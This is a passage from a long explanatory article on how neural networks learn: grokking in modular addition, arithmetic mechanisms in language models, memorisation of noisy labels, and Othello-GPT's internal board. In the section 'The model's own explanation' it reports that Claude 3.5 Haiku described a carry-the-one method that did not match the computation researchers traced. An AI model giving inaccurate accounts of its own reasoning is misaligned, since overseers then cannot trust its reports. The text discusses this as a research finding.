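An ordinary clock is small enough to work through by hand. For 8 + 7 modulo 12 with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. The 8 becomes 240 degrees, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87. The 7 becomes 210 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine −0.5. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and a sine of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, which is the point at 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. Reducing 15 to 3 takes no extra step, because a full turn around the circle returns to the same point.

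In step 3 the candidate 3 scores 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. A second frequency fixes this. With k = 5, each hour is 150 degrees, and the neighbours score −0.87:

| Distance of the candidate from 3 | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
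| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At frequency 14, a candidate 8 places away from the right answer scores 0.998, so frequency 14 alone would hardly distinguish the two. At frequency 35, the same candidate scores −0.990.

### Evidence that the network uses this method

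Some of the evidence comes from the network's parameters and activations. The network's first representation of the numbers had a noticeable amount of only six of the 56 distinct frequencies, and later parts used five of those six. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

Interventions provide stronger evidence. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's output, the error rose sharply. When they removed everything except those five, the error fell by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly harmful. Restricting the neurons' activity to ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, halved the error. Deleting only those ten directions made the network worse than random guessing. Few networks have passed a test this strict, in which replacing parts of the network with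 a written-out algorithm improves it. Other training runs settled on different frequencies, but all of their networks that were trained with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and generalised used some version of the same method.

Knowing the final method also let them look back at how it had formed. Barez and colleagues define a progress measure as a number, computed from a network's internals, that changes smoothly as a mechanism develops and can reveal it before behaviour changes. Nanda and colleagues used two. One was the error when they kept only the five frequencies. The other was the error on the training examples when they removed those five. Training turned out to have three phases:

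- Up to about pass 1,400, the network memorised. Its answers to the training examples did not depend on the five frequencies.
- From 1,400 to 9,400, removing the frequencies did more and more damage, so the trigonometric method was taking over. Ordinary training and test error hardly moved.
- From 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised answers faded from the parameters and test error collapsed.

The sudden jump in test accuracy was therefore the last stage of a gradual change. For thousands of passes the network contained a largely working general method, but leftovers from memorisation spoiled its answers to new sums. The researchers could compute these measures only after training, because they needed to know which frequencies the finished network used. They could not predict when the jump would come.

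### Why the general method replaced the memorised one

Once a network has memorised its examples, its training error is close to zero, so it isn't obvious why it should learn anything else. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change mainly to weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each training step, so that a parameter stays large only if it keeps reducing the error. Memorising takes more weight for each additional example, while the trigonometric method needs the same weight for a hundred sums as for ten thousand. With enough examples, the general method reaches the same training error with less weight. A false sum would not fit that method and would have to be memorised separately, which is why experimenters have also trained networks on sets of sums that include false ones.

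Several results fit this explanation. Without weight decay or a substitute for it, the network never generalised and showed no sign of forming the trigonometric method. When trained on 60% or more of the table, it generalised at once, but with 10% or 20% it had not generalised after 40,000 passes. For addition modulo 53, where the whole table is much smaller and so easier to memorise, the usual weight decay was too weak, but weight decay five times as strong worked. Barez and colleagues add that Varma and colleagues (2023) developed a theory of the competition between the two solutions and used it to predict effects that nobody had reported. One of these, which experiments confirmed, was "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it continues training on far fewer examples.

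Grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in the run on division modulo 97. Nanda and colleagues suspect that instabilities in training can have an effect similar to that of weight decay, and they also got grokking in some runs with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training. The broader claim is that something in training has to favour the simpler solution. That fits Freeborn's account of when a single general method should appear, since the system here was simple and training penalised complexity.

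This is about as clear a case as anyone has found of a network's internal structure matching the system it models, but that system is very small. The network generalised to new pairs of numbers, all from the same table and the same 113 symbols, so there was no different kind of input on which it could have failed.

### A bag of heuristics

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, along with everything else. Researchers usually study sums that a model answers without writing out any working. Many models treat a number such as 226 as one token, so they don't receive its digits separately.

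Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the method in four such models, studying Llama3-8B in the most detail. They ran a model on a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem, and measured how far the answer shifted. In the second half of the network, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for each operation. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of every number in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when the two numbers were the same.

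Several neurons of this kind can together answer a question that none of them could answer alone. Suppose the question is 226 − 68, and one neuron supports every answer from 150 to 180, another every answer from 140 to 165, and a third every answer ending in 8. Only 158, the correct answer, gets support from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between an algorithm and a memorised table.

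To test the idea, they switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on sums that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and by less on other sums. It didn't fall further because other heuristics still supported the right answer. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, accuracy fell almost to zero when they switched off 25 neurons in each layer whose patterns matched a particular sum. When a model got a sum wrong, the heuristics gave the right answer less support in total, even though slightly more of them matched the sum, on average, than when it got one right.

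Unlike the small network, Pythia-6.9B had no clean-up phase during training. Its heuristics built up gradually from the earliest version that could do arithmetic well, and Nikankin and colleagues found no earlier method that the heuristics replaced. However, the researchers chose the list of patterns by looking at the neurons, so they could only find rules that people recognise.

### A helix of numbers

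Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, together with Llama3.1-8B, and reached a conclusion much closer to that of Nanda and colleagues. They found that the models represent a number a by its position on a line and on four circles, which go round once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

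A line combined with a circle makes a helix. The numbers 36 and 86 are at the same point on the circle with period 10 because they end in the same digit, but they are at different points on the line and on the circle with period 100.

The models also use this helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activations with a helix for the right one, computed from the formula. This moved the output towards the right answer almost as much as inserting the real activations for the right number did. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order didn't have this effect. In GPT-J, they found that attention copies the two numbers to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for their sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer.

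They concluded that the models add angles, as the small network does. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two angles, and they acknowledge that this method may be only one of several the models use. The helix for the sum explained less of what happened in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models. Other researchers had found that some small networks trained on modular addition use a different procedure, the "Pizza" algorithm, so even a one-layer transformer can do it in more than one way. The models' accuracy is another reason for caution. On sums of two numbers below 100, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%, while the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed made almost no mistakes.

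The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even answers could be detecting the circle with period 2, and a neuron that responds to answers from 150 to 180 could be detecting the line. The helix describes how the models store numbers, and the heuristics describe what individual neurons do with them. The accounts disagree over whether the models use one general calculation or many rules that each cover some of the cases. Nikankin and colleagues think periodic features are only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that would settle the matter, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem.

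However, heuristics need not be tied to one way of writing a problem. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. A compact set of neurons served all three formats. When a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, they transplanted the activity of these neurons from the successful run to the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the failures. The transplant may simply have delivered the answer, because the neurons lie in layers where a probe can already find it. But the result still suggests that the models have one set of arithmetic machinery for all three formats.

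### Tracing 36 + 59

In a third approach, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model. The substitute consists of 30 million features, and they traced how these influenced one another on a given input. They checked the result by altering features in the original model.

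To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths in parallel. The approximate path combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The exact path used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the right answer. The exact step works like a lookup table, so the model has in effect memorised the sums of single digits, as schoolchildren do.

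This account overlaps with both of the others. Its features for approximate size resemble the range heuristics and the linear part of the helix, and its features for last digits resemble the remainder heuristics and the circle with period 10. It looks less like pure angle addition because the exact step is a lookup.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text with no explicit sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year of publication, the model has to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A memorised list of sums would not have helped there, since no sum appears in the text. By this test, a mixture of approximate and memorised parts can work on more kinds of input than the small network's exact method, which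 works only on its own 113 symbols.

The tracing method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and even then the traces captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

### Carrying, and where it goes wrong

Some newer models receive numbers one digit at a time, which makes carrying harder to avoid. They write a sum from left to right, so they have to compute what carries into each digit before writing the digits to its right. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined the activations of Qwen3-4B as it wrote each digit of sums of three ten-digit numbers.

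Wen and colleagues found that the model represents the carry as a continuous quantity. In 123 + 392 + 136, the last two digits give 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, or 1.51 hundreds, so the carry into the hundreds column is 1. They propose that the model estimates the 1.51 with some random error and then rounds down. If so, mistakes should be common when the true value is close to a whole number and rare when it is halfway between two. The observed errors followed this pattern, and the best fit gave a typical random error of about 0.05. With an error of that size, the model would estimate a true value of 0.99 as 1 or more about 42% of the time, while 1.51 would almost never produce a wrong carry. Shifting the activations toward a larger carry also raised the digit the model wrote, and a smaller shift was enough when the true value was close to the next whole number.

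A model can therefore have most of a calculation right and still write the wrong digit. Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the sum of the digits in a column and another to read the carry. When the model's digit was inconsistent with both, they replaced it with the digit the probes implied. This corrected about 30% of the wrong digits and raised accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6%, whereas prompting the model again corrected almost none. A probe trained to tell right digits from wrong ones was correct 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The activations therefore contain some information about errors, but only outside probes, trained with the right answers, made use of it.

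### The model's own explanation

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered that 36 + 59 is 95, Lindsey and colleagues also asked it how it got there. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same approximate and exact paths as before.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers a likely reason. The model learned to explain arithmetic from text in which people describe carrying the one. It learned to calculate an answer in a single step because training adjusted its parameters until the answers were right. No text describes the resulting method, and nothing in the training requires the model's explanation to match it.

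The addition case shows that a model can have a working internal method and still describe that method incorrectly. The explanation it gave was a valid way to add 36 and 59, but not the way it had used. This was one sum in one model, and the model's explanations are not always false. When the same model wrote out its working for the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. When it claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, they found no sign of any calculation. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, and a false explanation does not show that the model lacks a method. To find out when models can report their internal states, researchers have to compare the reports with states they have measured or altered themselves.

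## Learning from data with wrong labels

The small network that learned modular addition trained only on correct sums, but real datasets contain mistakes. Clothing1M is a collection of a million photographs from shopping websites, with labels taken from the surrounding text. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) reports that an estimated 38.5% of these labels are wrong. Reproducing a wrong label lowers a network's training error just as much as reproducing a right one. Experiments with deliberately wrong labels therefore test whether a network can still pick out the signal.

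### Networks that can memorise anything

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained networks to sort the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories, but replaced every training label with a random one. The networks still fitted the labels. One with 1.65 million parameters fitted all the random labels and scored 9.78% on new photographs, which is about chance. With the real labels, it also reached 100% in training, but scored between 86% and 89% on new photographs. A larger network fitted 95% of about a million random labels spread over a thousand categories.

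These networks had enough capacity to memorise every example, yet with real labels they still found the pattern. The standard explanation of generalisation didn't cover this, because it held that a network has to find a pattern when it lacks the capacity to memorise its examples. The usual precautions against memorising didn't explain it either. When Zhang and colleagues switched off both weight decay and the random cropping of training pictures, accuracy with real labels fell only from 89% to 86%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still presents it as a puzzle that a learning algorithm can choose from a very complex class of models and yet generalise well.

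What a network learns must therefore depend on its data as well as its size. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and accuracy on new photographs declined steadily as the share of random labels grew. Networks can learn some structure even when all the labels are random, because the photographs have not changed. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), training on random labels sometimes helped networks that were then trained on fresh photographs, and sometimes hurt them because their later layers had become too specialised.

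### Shared patterns come first

The order in which a network learns things explains part of the puzzle. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network 100 times from different starting points, each time for a single pass through the data. With real images, the network got some examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run. With random noise instead, all the examples were about equally difficult. Some real examples are easy because they share patterns with many others, and a network can learn those patterns before it memorises individual examples. Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout, with well-chosen settings, made it harder for networks to fit noise without making them worse on real data.

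Liu and colleagues flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and trained an ordinary network on the result. Early in training, the network classified many of the mislabelled photographs correctly. Later it memorised the false labels and gave those instead.

This happens because each example changes the parameters in proportion to p − y for each category, where p is the probability the network gives that category and y is 1 for the labelled category and 0 for the others. Suppose 64 of 100 photographs have the right label. At the start, the network gives all ten categories a probability of about 0.1, so every photograph pushes towards its own label with a strength of 0.9. The right labels push with a total strength of 58 towards patterns that many photographs share, while the wrong labels push with a total of 32 in scattered directions. Once the network gives the true category a probability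 of 0.95, each right label pushes with a strength of only 0.05, or about 3 in total. The wrong labels now push with a total of nearly 36, and the network memorises them.

Liu and colleagues proved that the same sequence occurs in a simple linear classifier, so it doesn't depend on having many layers. They also prevented the second stage by adding a term to the training error that pulls the network's outputs towards a running average of its own earlier predictions. This raised accuracy on new photographs from 82% to 89% when 40% of the labels were randomised, and from 54% to 74% when 80% were. The early predictions therefore contained information about which labels were wrong, but ordinary training overwrote it.

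### Random errors cancel, systematic errors don't

A network can recover the truth from bad labels as long as the true label is still the most common one. Suppose there are ten classes and someone redraws 40% of the labels at random from all ten. A redrawn label is right one time in ten, so the probabilities are

true label: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64
each other label: 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04.

More than a third of the labels are now wrong, but the true label is still 16 times as likely as any other. A network that learned these probabilities exactly and chose the most likely label would always be right. In general, with K classes and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the true label is the most likely as long as fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong, which is 90% for ten classes. Priebe, Huang and colleagues proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022)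 that, below this limit, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the amount of data grows.

In practice, networks can get surprisingly close to the limit. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled handwritten digit. The true label then had a probability of about 0.109, against 0.099 for each wrong label, and the best network still classified 91% of new digits correctly. More noise does require more correctly labelled data. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random ones for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

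None of this helps when the errors all favour the same wrong label. If annotators label 60% of cat photographs "lynx", the most likely label for a cat is "lynx", and more data will only make the network more confident in it. Testing on held-back photographs won't reveal the problem if the same annotators labelled them. Rolnick and colleagues also tried errors biased towards particular classes, and found that networks still performed well as long as the correct label was at least slightly more common than any wrong one. A systematic error recurs in new data from the same source, so a network can't distinguish it from signal, even though it comes from how people label cats rather than from the cats themselves.

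### Counting the bits

Minimum description length makes the difference between a rule and a list of accidents precise. The idea, which Freeborn uses to define memorisation, is to choose the hypothesis H that gives the shortest total description of the data D:

L(H) + L(D | H).

Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number needed to state whatever the hypothesis leaves out.

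Take 1,000 examples with ten possible labels. Listing the labels one by one costs log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits each, or 3,322 bits. Now suppose that a rule takes 500 bits to state and gets 90% of the labels right. The full description has three parts:

| Part of the description | Bits |
|---|---|
| The rule | 500 |
| Which 100 examples are exceptions (1,000 × 0.469) | 469 |
| The label of each exception (100 × log₂ 9) | 317 |
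| Total | 1,286 |

The rule saves many bits, even though it is wrong about one in ten examples. If all the labels were random, no rule would save any, and listing the labels in 3,322 bits would be about the best option.

The calculation changes if the exceptions follow a pattern, such as one careless annotator always confusing the same two classes. If that pattern takes 50 bits to state, the shortest description of all the data includes both the rule and the annotator's mistake, and takes 550 bits.

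Shortcuts mislead for a similar reason. Imagine 1,000 photographs of cows and camels in which 97% of the cows stand on grass and 97% of the camels stand on sand. A rule about the animals' shapes might take 400 bits and have no exceptions. The rule "grass means cow" might take 20 bits, plus 194 to mark the 3% of photographs it gets wrong. The shortcut therefore takes 214 bits and compresses the data better, but it fails on a cow at the beach. With 10,000 photographs, marking the exceptions would take about 1,940 bits, and the shape rule would be the better compression. But if every cow in the collection stood on grass, more data of that kind would never favour the shape rule. Freeborn therefore treats compression as necessary for understanding but not sufficient.

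### A rule and its exceptions in one network

It is hard to tell which parts of a network hold the rule and which hold the exceptions when the network is trained on photographs, but much easier when it is trained on modular arithmetic, because researchers know the trigonometric method that networks use there. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 97, using half of the 9,409 possible sums. They gave random answers to 35% of the training sums, or about 1,650. Their main network had a single hidden layer of 500 neurons.

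Without weight decay or any similar penalty, the network learned both the rule and about 1,650 exceptions to it. It gave the false answers to the corrupted training sums and was nearly 100% right on sums it had never seen.

Doshi and colleagues then looked for each of these among the neurons. A neuron that takes part in the trigonometric method has weights that rise and fall in a regular wave as the input number goes from 0 to 96. To measure this, they broke each neuron's weights down into frequencies, with strengths a, and computed

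Σa⁴ / (Σa²)².

The result is high if one frequency dominates and low if many contribute. The neurons fell into two groups, one strongly periodic and the other not.

The researchers removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the least periodic neurons, the network lost its false answers but stayed accurate on new sums and on the correctly labelled training sums. When they started with the most periodic neurons, it lost the ability to do new sums but kept the false answers. This is strong evidence that the network stored the rule and the exceptions in largely separate groups of neurons.

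Weight decay changed what the network learned during training. At a strength of 5, the trained network had memorised only some of the false answers, and at 15 it had memorised none. At 15, its answers matched the labels on about 65% of the training examples, and it gave the true answers to the corrupted training sums and to all the new sums. With such penalties, the network first learned both the rule and the false answers, and then its training accuracy suddenly dropped as it lost the false answers. At a strength of 20, the network learned the rule and then lost that too, because its weights shrank towards zero.

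Dropout favoured the periodic neurons because several of them can share a frequency, so the network can still apply the rule when some are switched off. Batch normalisation, which rescales the neurons' outputs during training, left the memorising neurons in place but reduced their output. In small transformers and deeper networks, however, only weight decay led the network to reject all the false labels.

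A network that answers correctly where its training data were wrong has corrected itself only in a loose sense. Weight decay removed the false answers because each took up weight that served no other sum. There is no sign that the network compared them with the rule and found them wrong. If the 1,650 exceptions had been true, like irregular verbs in a language, the same weight decay would have removed them too and made the network worse. The researchers also chose the strength of the weight decay, and they knew the right answers when they judged the result. A person could still use the trained network to find errors in the data by listing the training sums on which its answer differs from the label. In that case the person makes the comparison, whereas intrinsic self-correction would require a trained model to revise an answer of its own.

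### Fitting noise at little cost

Researchers call it benign overfitting when a model fits the noise in its training data exactly and still predicts new cases well. Doshi and colleagues' network without weight decay is an unusually clear example, because it stored the false answers in neurons that hardly affected other sums. A network with few spare neurons would have to distort the rule to fit the exceptions. Consistent with this, Arpit and colleagues found that networks reading handwritten digits needed more capacity to perform their best when some training examples were noise. The harm from overfitting depends on the task. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with photographs, every increase in random labels reduced accuracy.

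Spare capacity may also explain double descent, which Belkin and colleagues described in 2019. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls, then rises as the model becomes just large enough to fit every training example, and then falls again. At the peak, the model can hardly fit the noise without distorting its other predictions. Larger models can fit the same data in many ways, and training seems to favour the simpler ones.

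### Rare truths that look like mistakes

Ignoring examples that don't fit the general pattern is a good policy only if they are mistakes. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argued that for many kinds of data a learner has to memorise such exceptions. Suppose that a collection of bird photographs contains a single picture of an unusual species. Memorising it is useless if it is a freak or a labelling error, but if it is the only example of a group that makes up one in every few thousand birds, memorising it will help with every later member of that group. One picture isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a learner that memorises rare but correct examples has to memorise some mistakes too.

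Feldman defines how far a network has memorised example i as a difference between two probabilities:

mem(i) = P(right on i after training with i) − P(right on i after training without i).

How much accuracy a learner loses by not memorising depends on how many examples are the only ones of their kind. Feldman considered 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 groups, where the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples would be the only one from their group. A learner that fitted none of these would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner.

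Feldman and Zhang tested this in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) by training 2,000 networks on random subsets of ImageNet, a dataset of labelled photographs. About 32% of the training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing all of these lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,462 test images whose accuracy depended noticeably on memorised training images, and for 1,298 of them it depended on just one. The memorised images usually looked like the test images they affected. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new combinations of rare features that a network has memorised separately.

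The memorised images were a mixture of unusual cases and labelling errors, as Feldman predicted. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, likewise treats useful and useless memorised examples as indistinguishable during training. The argument doesn't apply to a mislabelled example from a large group, because the other members reveal the right label and memorising the wrong one can do harm. In modular addition every sum belongs to the same group, so Doshi and colleagues' network could safely discard all its exceptions. Discarding every exception may not be safe for a network that learns about birds or history.

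### How much a language model can store

Language models train on so much text that they can't memorise most of it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much they can memorise by training small transformers on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 11 bits per token, or 704 bits in total. They then calculated how many bits the trained model saved in encoding the sequences. As the dataset grew, the saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters could store about 5,000 sequences.

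The exact figure depends on the set-up. Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), estimated about 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 for another family of small transformers with random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters would hold about 3.6 gigabytes, far less than the roughly 7 terabytes of training text that Morris and colleagues mention for a model of that size.

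In the experiments on real text, double descent appeared just as the information in the dataset exceeded the model's capacity. This may be because a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to use what the passages have in common. That should make it less likely to learn isolated errors, which take up capacity and help it predict only one passage. A false claim that appears in thousands of documents takes up much less capacity per passage, because the model can store it once and use it every time.

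### Contradictory and false text

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how much the pattern of the errors matters. The training text gave right and wrong solutions to mathematical problems equally often, and the experiments varied how the wrong ones arose. The measure was the correct solution's share of the probability that a model gave to all the solutions under consideration:

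share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + ΣP(false)).

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. Models with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters gave these results:

| Wrong solutions in the training text | Share for the correct solution |
|---|---|
| None | 96–99% |
| A different random error each time | 55–57% |
| One false rule, applied consistently | 49–51% |
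| An error that depends on one digit of the problem | 43–45% |

The models slightly preferred the truth to random errors, but they did not prefer it to a consistent false rule. The low score in the last row could mean either that the models had moved towards the false answers or that they were less sure of the arithmetic. When answers following a consistent false rule outnumbered true answers by 60 to 40, a smaller model preferred the false answer in 72% of cases.

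The evidence went against Krestnikov's expectation that description length would explain the preference. Lengthening a false rule from one stored constant to as many as 64 did not make models favour the truth more. Models also slightly preferred the truth to one short false rule, for reasons that remain unclear. Description length is a good measure of how compact a rule is, but these experiments don't show that training works by minimising it.

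False text can also displace facts that a model has already learned. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training four Qwen2.5 models on text about 52 familiar facts. Some of the text asserted a particular wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France. When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the wrong answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% false they gave it 27–33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55%. The proportion of unclear answers hardly changed, so the models switched directly from one answer to the other. Inserting activations from a clean version of the model restored the preference for the right answer in up to 57% of cases.

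A model may repeat a falsehood without relying on it everywhere. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight language models on false content and asked them about it directly. The models gave the false answer at least 95.8% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, training on false rather than truthful content raised the share of choices that matched the false answer by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The false content changed the models' answers far more than their choices in the game, as one would expect if they stored the false fact separately instead of building it into a single model of the world.

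## Othello: a board the network was never shown

A network that learns modular addition receives both numbers in every problem. In many other systems, the data never show the current state, so a predictor has to infer it from past events. A board game is a simple example, because a list of moves doesn't show the board.

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares, which starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. The players take turns placing a disc, which must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

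A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves shows which squares are occupied but not which player holds them. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, known as Othello-GPT, solely to predict the next move in such lists. The input represented each of the 60 playable squares with an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in it showed that C4 is next to B4, or that there was a board at all.

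Li and colleagues prepared one data set of about 140,000 championship games, a fifth of which they held back for testing, and another with 20 million training games made of random legal moves. On new games, the network's top-ranked move was illegal 5.17% of the time after training on championship games and 0.01% of the time after training on random ones. An untrained network's top-ranked move was illegal 93.29% of the time. Most later work uses the network trained on random games.

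To test for memorisation, they trained another network without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That removed a quarter of the game tree, yet the error rate was still only 0.02%. The result rules out memorisation of whole games. It is weaker evidence of how the network handles unfamiliar boards, because players can reach the same board through different orders of moves.

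### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to tell from the network's activations whether the square was empty, black or white. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. An untrained network still passes on some information about the moves, so this comparison shows that the probes couldn't work out the board from that information alone. However, linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares even in the trained network. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this left open the possibility that the probes with a hidden layer were computing part of the board state themselves.

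The next step was to change the board inside the network and see whether its predictions followed:

1. Give the network part of a game and let the probes read the board.
2. Choose one disc, say a white one, and adjust the activations at the latest move in small steps until the probe reads it as black.
3. Run the next layer, make the same adjustment there, and continue to the last layer.
4. Compare the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

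For example, suppose it is black's turn and one row has a black disc on C4, white discs on D4 and E4, and nothing on F4. Black can play F4, which traps the two white discs. If E4 were black, a disc on F4 would trap nothing in that row. So if the network uses the board that the probes read, changing E4 to black on that board should make the network much less likely to predict F4, unless F4 is legal along some other line.

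Li and colleagues compared the altered board's N legal moves with the network's top N predictions, counting both the illegal moves predicted and the legal moves missed. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game can reach, and the network averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the intervention. No training game could have contained these boards, so the network can't have been retrieving a stored response to them.

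One result in these experiments looks a little like self-correction. In one case that Li and colleagues examined closely, they changed the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, and the next layer changed it back. The edit lasted only when they repeated it in later layers. This is probably because later layers still receive information about the earlier moves and use it to compute the square again. Recomputing the square makes the board robust to damage, but doesn't require the network to detect that the board was wrong.

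### Mine and yours

Neel Nanda, who had led the modular addition study, suspected that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to label discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to distinguish the discs of the player about to move ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours"). These probes were right on 99.6% of squares at the best layer, while linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75.0%.

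Suppose, for example, that an activation is +1 when a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. On black's turn +1 means black, and on white's turn it means white. Over a whole game, a linear probe can't use this activation to work out the disc's colour, even though the activation and whose turn it is together determine it. A probe with a hidden layer can combine the two, which is why the flexible probes had succeeded.

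The new labels also made the interventions much simpler. Adding a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activations at each layer was enough to change the owner of a disc, and the predictions then contained 0.10 mistakes on average. Some of the network's attention components used only every other move, so they processed one player's moves separately from the other's.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, provides a baseline for judging the 99.6% figure. A simple program predicted the board from where each player had moved, without working out which discs had flipped. It got about 80% of squares right, because many squares are empty and many discs still have their original colour. The linear probe for black and white did worse, so its score was not evidence of an internal board. Garg's linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was right on 98.6% of squares, making 92% fewer errors than the simple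 program.

There is also some evidence that the network represents one board rather than 64 unrelated facts. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, use a probe that combines a code for each square with a code for each kind of occupant. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that this probe was right on 99.2% of squares, compared with 99.4% for ordinary linear probes, and needed only 58% as many parameters.

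The representation that Li and colleagues called "nonlinear in an essential way" was nonlinear only under the labels they had chosen, black and white. Those are the obvious labels for someone looking at a board, but "mine" and "yours" are better for predicting legal moves, because the rules are the same for both players and the network then has to learn them only once. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a structure is missing. But researchers who try enough labels will eventually find one that fits by luck, so it matters that the interventions worked too.

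### A board built from local rules

A person following a game from a list of moves would update the board after each move, up to 60 times. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it has to combine the effects of all the moves in a few steps instead.

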